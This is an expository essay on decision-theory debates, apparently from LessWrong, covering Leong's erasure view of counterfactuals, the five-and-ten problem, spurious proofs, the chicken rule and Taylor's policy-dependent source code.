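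- "The box in front of you contains $1 million" could apply to every alternative or only to the actual world. A longer version, which gives both possible amounts before adding that the box is full this time, suggests that the range applies everywhere and the amount only here.

Leong saw that this could undermine erasure. If the wording already limits the million to the actual world, we have nothing to erase, and if the wording is ambiguous, the real task is to resolve the ambiguity. A sceptical commenter replied that both versions in each pair mean the same thing, because there is only one world and other possibilities exist only in the mind. Leong largely shared that intuition, but thought people could still construct a meaningful, though not unique, notion of counterfactuals.

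Leong then applied the idea to the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. People who imagine a one-boxer taking both boxes also change the prediction, but when they imagine a non-smoker smoking, they do not add the lesion. Leong's physical explanation was that it is hard to separate a decision from the brain that makes it, but easy to imagine that the lesion's hormones never reach the brain. Leong also pointed to convention, since a predictor that fails to predict seems to spoil the puzzle, whereas a lesion that causes only cancer still has a purpose in the story.

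One commenter agreed about the conventions and wanted to go further, letting each problem keep the quirks of the idea it expresses instead of giving it a standard interpretation. The commenter saw counterfactuals mainly as tools an agent uses to plan. Leong admitted a tension between counterfactuals being a convention and being useful for planning, and did not know how to fully resolve it.

The tension matters because counterfactuals determine which decisions count as good, and a good decision should not depend on how people happen to talk. In *What makes counterfactuals comparable?* (2020), Leong gives the example of a medical trial in which the people who take aspirin are healthy and most of the others have cancer, so the trial is not a fair test of aspirin. Causal decision theorists can make a similar complaint about Newcomb's problem. They admit that one-boxers end up richer, but object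 that only the one-boxers had a full box in front of them.

A commenter named Vojta proposed that two scenarios are comparable if both are possible in the model we are using and consistent with what we have observed. By this definition, an agent that uses everything it knows about the transparent box cannot compare one-boxing with two-boxing. But Vojta added that people relax their models in similar ways. Someone who knows that May has 31 days will readily imagine that it has 30, but not 370. The world also constrains these conventions, as *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* illustrates with electrical circuits. We choose which "what if" questions to ask about a circuit, but a brief summary of each component is enough to answer a whole class of questions about voltage and current, while other questions would require far more information.

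Convention can therefore settle how to interpret a puzzle, but not how well an agent will do. Suppose everyone agreed that "the box is full" holds in every alternative. On paper, two-boxing would then pay $1,001,000. But if we built a thousand two-boxers and sent them to a perfect predictor, each would find an empty box and leave with $1,000. Someone deciding which agent to build has a good reason to use the raw counterfactuals under any convention. A causal decision theorist can accept these payoffs and still deny that they measure the quality of a choice made after the box's contents are fixed, and agreeing on wording won't resolve that dispute.

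## The five-and-ten problem and the dispute over impossible actions

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It prefers more money to less and knows its own source code, and there is no predictor. The agent should obviously take the $10, but it is hard to find a general method of reasoning that leads it to do so, because an agent that can work out its own choice has to evaluate an action that it knows it will not take.

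LessWrong's wiki page *5-and-10* informally describes two ways an agent can wrongly choose $5 over $10. In the first, the agent knows that it always takes the larger sum. It supposes that it takes the $5, infers that $5 must be more than $10, and decides to take it. In the second, the agent looks for true statements of the form "if I take this bill, I get that much" and acts on the one with the highest payoff. It knows that it will never take the $5. In logic, an "if" statement with a false first half is true whatever its second half is, so "if I take the $5, I get a million" counts as true, and the agent takes the $5.

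The second story does not explain how a sound reasoner can end up with the $5. In that story, the agent takes the $5 after believing it never would. That belief was false, so a sound reasoner could not have proved it.

### A proof that makes its own conclusion true

Consider a program that takes the $5 if it can prove that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing, and otherwise takes the $10. Let T be the statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing". Let G be the statement "if the agent can prove G, then T". G refers to itself, but logicians have a standard technique for constructing such statements. A commenter on Jessica Taylor's *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* (2020) set out the argument for any two actions, and for the two bills it goes like this:

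1. Suppose the agent can prove G.
2. Then it can also prove that it can prove G, because checking a proof is a mechanical task.
3. From G and the fact that it can prove G, the agent can prove T.
4. An agent that proves T takes the $5.
5. It therefore does not take the $10, so T is true, because its first half is false.
6. We have now shown that if the agent can prove G, then T. But that is G itself, so we have proved G.
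7. The agent knows its own code and can follow the same reasoning, so it can prove G too. By steps 2 to 4, it proves T and takes the $5.

The agent's conclusion is true. Because the agent never takes the $10, "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" and "if it takes the $10, it gets $10" are both true. T is called a spurious counterfactual, and the argument for it is called a spurious proof. The proof uses Löb's theorem, by which a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P. The agent can show that proving T would make T true, so it can prove T.

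The usual remedy is the chicken rule, under which the agent does the opposite of any action it proves it will take. Suppose an agent with this rule proved T. It can also prove, from the description of the problem, that taking the $10 pays $10. Together these imply that it will not take the $10, so the rule makes it take the $10. It then gets $10, which makes T false. A sound proof system never proves anything false, so this agent never proves T. Another remedy, epsilon exploration, makes the agent act at random with a small probability, so that it is never certain of its choice.

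The same commenter pointed out that the chicken rule fails in Troll Bridge, a similar puzzle in which a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it because of faulty reasoning.

### Forgetting the goal

If the agent keeps the belief that it maximises utility, it can only take the $10, and the problem is trivial. Leong therefore erases that belief. The agent remembers only that it takes the $5 with some probability *p* and the $10 with probability 1 − *p*. Its expected payoff is:

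5*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 5*p*

The expected payoff is highest when *p*, the probability of taking the $5, is 0, so the agent should take the $10. Every value of *p* describes an agent that could exist, so the comparison does not require a false supposition. Leong saw no harm in the agent forgetting whether it maximises utility, because it can compare the payoffs without knowing this. The agent does not need epsilon exploration either.

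This gives an outside observer a clear reason to prefer the $10, but it does not explain how an agent that can read its own code would avoid working out *p* again. Leong thought that proof-based methods get around this, and called them tricks for acting as though we had forgotten something without forgetting it. An agent with the chicken rule still has its code, but it cannot deduce its choice, so it can consider both bills as if it had erased the information. Leong wanted to keep these methods, which work well for reflective problems and may be easier to program, but to justify them by comparing consistent worlds. One reader asked if this was like justifying deontology, an ethics of rules, in terms of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results.

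In 2022 Leong described spurious counterfactuals as a bug in systems that use the "if" of logic instead of the "if" of counterfactuals, and expected almost any other design to avoid it. Taylor pointed out that evidential decision theory can fail without any spurious proof, because an agent that is certain it will take the $5 has no defined expected utility for taking the $10. Leong accepted that the problem was broader than it had seemed, but still thought it was hard only for particular systems.

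### Judging an agent or designing one

Abram Demski, who had argued that agents literally make situations inconsistent, also objected to calling a problem trivial before anyone erases information. Leong then narrowed his claim, saying only that the problem is trivial under its most straightforward interpretation. Both needed a different interpretation to give the agent several options. Demski's lets the agent consider impossible actions, while Leong's erases information until the actions are possible.

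Leong complained that nobody had a criterion for which impossible actions count as options. Demski answered that the agent's program supplies the list of options. A robot has a clear set of possible actions, even if its code can reliably predict which one it will take. The hard part is working out the consequences of the others. Leong replied that some agents use shortcuts and never run through a list, and that we can fairly criticise an agent for overlooking a good action. Demski's answer works for someone writing the program, but someone judging the agent cannot rely on the list in its code if that list might be part of the mistake.

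Demski then traced much of the disagreement to two versions of the five-and-ten problem. In Leong's version, a decision theorist receives a complete description of a world, including the agent. The agent takes one of the bills, and the theorist has to judge whether it chose well. In Demski's version, the theorist receives a world with the agent missing and has to design an agent that takes the $10. The agent will know its own code and be able to reason about it, whatever code the theorist writes. It must also reach the $10 by reasoning that works on other problems, so the theorist can't just write "take the $10".

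Leong agreed with this description. In Demski's version, the chicken rule counts as a solution to the five-and-ten problem, and an agent that follows it need not see any puzzle about impossible actions. Leong thought that such an agent was still implicitly reasoning about impossible actions, and that we need an independent standard to tell whether it does so correctly. At that point, Leong would have been satisfied with a clear criterion for an outside evaluator. Demski conceded that from this perspective it is better to reject problems with a predetermined action, or call them trivial. But Demski thought much of the confusion about decisions arises because the agent itself has to judge.

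Demski also doubted that erasure explains much. Leong had said that a criterion for what to forget would solve logical counterfactuals "for free". Demski compared this to saying that an account of logical counterfactuals would solve decision theory for free, because forgetting has "so many free parameters" that it hardly reduces the problem. Leong replied that deontology and virtue ethics have many free parameters too, and that the work was at a very early stage. Leong also admitted that "for free" was a slight exaggeration, since we would still have to explain why we care about raw counterfactuals, but expected this to be easier than explaining why we should care about inconsistent situations.

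Leong's solution to the five-and-ten problem shows why Demski's objection matters. Leong forgets the agent's goal but remembers what each bill is worth. If we also forgot the bills' values, we would have no reason to prefer the $10. The method doesn't specify how much to forget, and we stop in the right place because we already know the answer. Leong's comparison with ethical theories does not help much, since a theory with many free parameters also doesn't determine what to do until someone sets them.

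Demski also worried that Leong's approach was not embedded enough. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, and so is a decision theorist. Leong wanted to start from a complete description of a world, work out what decision problem an outside observer should see in it, and only then ask how the agent should see the problem. Leong thought that starting with an abstract decision problem, as Demski did, risked building in unexamined assumptions about how the problem relates to the real world. Demski replied that a theorist inside the world may be unable to describe it completely, and that the true world may not be among the possibilities the theorist can consider. Demski wanted a decision theory that behaves well even then, and argued that committing firmly to the outside view could introduce assumptions that we later have to discard.

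Neither Leong nor Demski persuaded the other, and Demski concluded that they mostly disagreed about what to investigate first, which was up to each of them. When another reader thanked Leong for collecting and summarising so much past work, Leong warned that the post was an "idiosyncratic take" and that it might not have convinced anyone else yet. People still link to the post occasionally, as someone did in March 2026 in a comment on a post about causal diagrams.

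### Leong's partial retreat

In September 2019, Leong withdrew part of the case against inconsistent situations. Leong had argued in the January post that other counterfactuals matter only because they stand in for raw ones. Leong now considered raw counterfactuals an especially useful model, but not the only one, and called the earlier dismissal of the alternatives too absolute.

One practical reason was that an agent often can't tell in advance which of its options are consistent. A utility maximiser can't choose an option it knows is worse, but it may have to examine the option to find that out. It would therefore be useful for the agent to score every option, including the impossible ones, and pick the one with the highest score.

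Leong suggested treating an inconsistent situation as a data structure instead of a set of logical statements. Suppose a list contains "mouse alive", "cat alive" and "cat dead". In standard logic, the contradiction about the cat proves that the mouse is dead too. But a program that only looks up the mouse will find that it is alive and can assign a utility on that basis. This shows how to score an impossible option without deriving everything from it, but not why an agent should care about the score. Leong admitted to having no good answer to that question.

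### Changing the source code

Taylor's April 2020 post opposed logical counterfactuals altogether. If a robot learns that its source code is A, then takes action X, and still believes that it could have taken action Y, it seems to need a logical counterfactual in which A outputs Y. Taylor offered two ways to avoid needing one.

Counterfactual nonrealism denies that there is any fact about what would have happened. Before the robot acts, it is uncertain what it will do and can compare the possibilities using ordinary "if" statements. Once it knows its action, the statements about other actions are true only because their "if" clauses are false. The view makes it hard for one agent to evaluate another's choice, because the two may know different things, and it leaves the robot open to spurious proofs.

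Taylor preferred policy-dependent source code. On this view, if the robot had taken Y, it would have had different code, perhaps B, and would have seen B when it looked, so the imagined world is consistent. The spurious proof depends on showing that code A outputs a particular action. Because the robot expects to have different code if it acts differently, that proof does not prevent it from evaluating the alternative, so Taylor considered the chicken rule unnecessary.

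This is close to Leong's proposal to replace the agent's function *f* with another function *f*′, and Demski's objection applies to both. Suppose an agent has often faced the choice between $5 and $10, and going left has always paid $10. To evaluate going right, it imagines a world in which its code goes right despite that experience. The most plausible such world may be very different from ours, and going right there might pay $100. The agent would then go right in the real world for no good reason. Demski sketched a case in which an agent might never learn to go left more than about 90 percent of the time, though he admitted to playing "fast and loose" with how it would reason.

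Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals are even stranger, since they require a program that maximises payoffs to choose the smaller one. It is easier to believe that an agent that goes right was never a pure maximiser. Demski then found the idea more plausible but still expected it to fail. Leong's formula for the two bills avoids the objection because each bill has the same value for every *p*. If we instead look for a likely world in which the agent takes the $5, consistency alone does not guarantee that the bills keep those values.

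Another commenter suggested using code identical to A except that it outputs Y in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as one version of policy-dependent source code. It would also specify how *f* and *f*′ are similar, which Leong had left unstated. But Taylor had already warned that inserting special cases into the code can be "stupid", and that doing so could lead to a bad outcome in a problem like Troll Bridge.

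Leong agreed that logical counterfactuals make no sense taken literally, and found the focus on policies fresh. The main disagreement was over nonrealism. An "if" statement tells us what an action leads to only if the action is consistent with everything else we accept. Leong argued that we therefore need either to erase information or to restrict the logic so that contradictions do no damage, and that a restricted logic needs some justification beyond seeming to work. Taylor answered that an agent may be uncertain about its own action and consider contradictory worlds, as long as it can't discover the contradiction before deciding. This describes how a limited agent deliberates, but it is little help to Leong's outside observer, who already knows what the agent will do.

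### Why counterfactuals matter at all

In *The Nature of Counterfactuals* (2021), Leong turned to how we justify a method of constructing counterfactuals. If people construct counterfactuals because they are useful, we have to show that one method works better than another. We do this by imagining using different methods in different circumstances, which already relies on counterfactuals. Leong concluded that we can understand counterfactuals only from within counterfactual reasoning, and thought that a circular justification might be acceptable if the alternative was to have none.

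On 1 January 2022, Leong offered $1,000 for the best post that engaged with this idea, explaining that working on it alone was lonely and that good feedback was hard to get. The winning post, *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, by a forum member called tailcalled, argued that causality is real but counterfactuals are not, and that we make counterfactuals by altering a model of the causes in the world. According to the post, evolution can explain why we do this without a circular argument, because organisms that reason causally leave more descendants, and we can state that fact without asking what would have happened otherwise. Tailcalled admitted that some circularity might return when we say that they leave more descendants *because* they reason causally.

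Tailcalled also sketched a proof that, under some simplifying assumptions, someone deploying a program to achieve certain results should choose one that follows causal decision theory. One assumption is that the program affects the world only through its outputs. If others can read its code and predict what it will do, the proof no longer applies. The argument therefore leaves out the cases that led Leong to look for an alternative to causal decision theory. A commenter added that we already need a decision theory to judge which of two decision theories performs better.

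Later in 2022, Leong traced the confusion to a change in how we understand the world. We ordinarily think of choosing as selecting among several futures that are all really open to us. If the world is deterministic, only one future is open, so we have to find a new meaning for "the best possible choice". In Newcomb's problem, we want the alternatives to share a past so that the comparison is fair, but this conflicts with wanting them to fit the laws of physics and the predictor's accuracy.

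Leong had previously thought the case for one-boxing was complete once it no longer relied on backwards causation. This now seemed insufficient to Leong because it did not explain why consistency should matter more than a shared past. Leong could have replied that without a consistent predictor it would no longer be Newcomb's problem, but this would make the answer a matter of social convention, which Leong now considered useful only for describing how people use counterfactuals. Leong hoped that studying how evolution produced the intuitions favoring consistency and a shared past would help reconcile them.
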